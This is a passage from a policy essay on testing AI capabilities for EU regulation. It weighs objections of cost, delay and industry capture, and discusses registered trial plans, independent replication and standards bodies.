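The full procedure is expensive, and the trial guidelines acknowledge that some research teams will struggle to follow the procedure they set out. France's AI evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with light tests and do more only if those find something. The staged procedure can work the same way. Running an agent that does nothing costs very little, and if that agent passes the test, nobody needs to pay for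 a replication until the test is repaired.

Some costs will stay high. UK AISI says there is no settled best practice yet for evaluating whole AI systems, as opposed to models, so early evaluators will spend money on methods that turn out to work poorly. Realistic trials with novices or defended networks will always need people and time. If nobody is willing to pay for such a trial, the threshold can still be used to guide developers or choose models for a closer look, but using it to block a product is hard to justify.

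Delay is a stronger objection, because the danger may arrive before the test is finished. The EU was already running late when it published the postponement on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original deadlines, so careful companies had to prepare for duties that then didn't apply. Adding trials to that process could have made the timing worse.

Much of that delay is avoidable if the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, such as registration and incident reports, can take effect without waiting for the testing. CEN and CENELEC had adopted a standard on quality management by 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Each stage of testing also needs a deadline. Even with these measures, a year-long trial would probably be too slow for an ability that is changing quickly, and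 regulators would have to choose between a smaller trial and the emergency route.

The third objection is that large AI companies could take over the process, because they have the models, most of the data and many of the experts. CEN and CENELEC say that their AI committee has attracted the widest participation of any European AI standards work, including small companies and civil society groups. But their fast-track drafting group consists of experts who were already active, which favours organisations that had the resources to take part from the start. A case before the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, involved a request to the Commission for documents showing the affiliations of the committee's experts. It seems the public should know at least the affiliations of people who write standards with legal effect.

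Publishing affiliations makes conflicts of interest easier to spot, though it doesn't prevent capture. Independent replication is a stronger safeguard, since a company can't choose only the tests on which its models look good. Public funding for the replicators would reduce their dependence on the companies they test. It would also help smaller developers, who might otherwise be unable to afford a test that their larger competitors helped design.

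Companies could also use the procedure to stall by asking for another study whenever a result went against them, much as tobacco companies did. The registered plan limits this by setting, before the trial, what evidence would be enough and when the decision is due. A company that wants more research after that date has to explain what was missing from the plan. The regulator can then order the extra study while the rule is in force.
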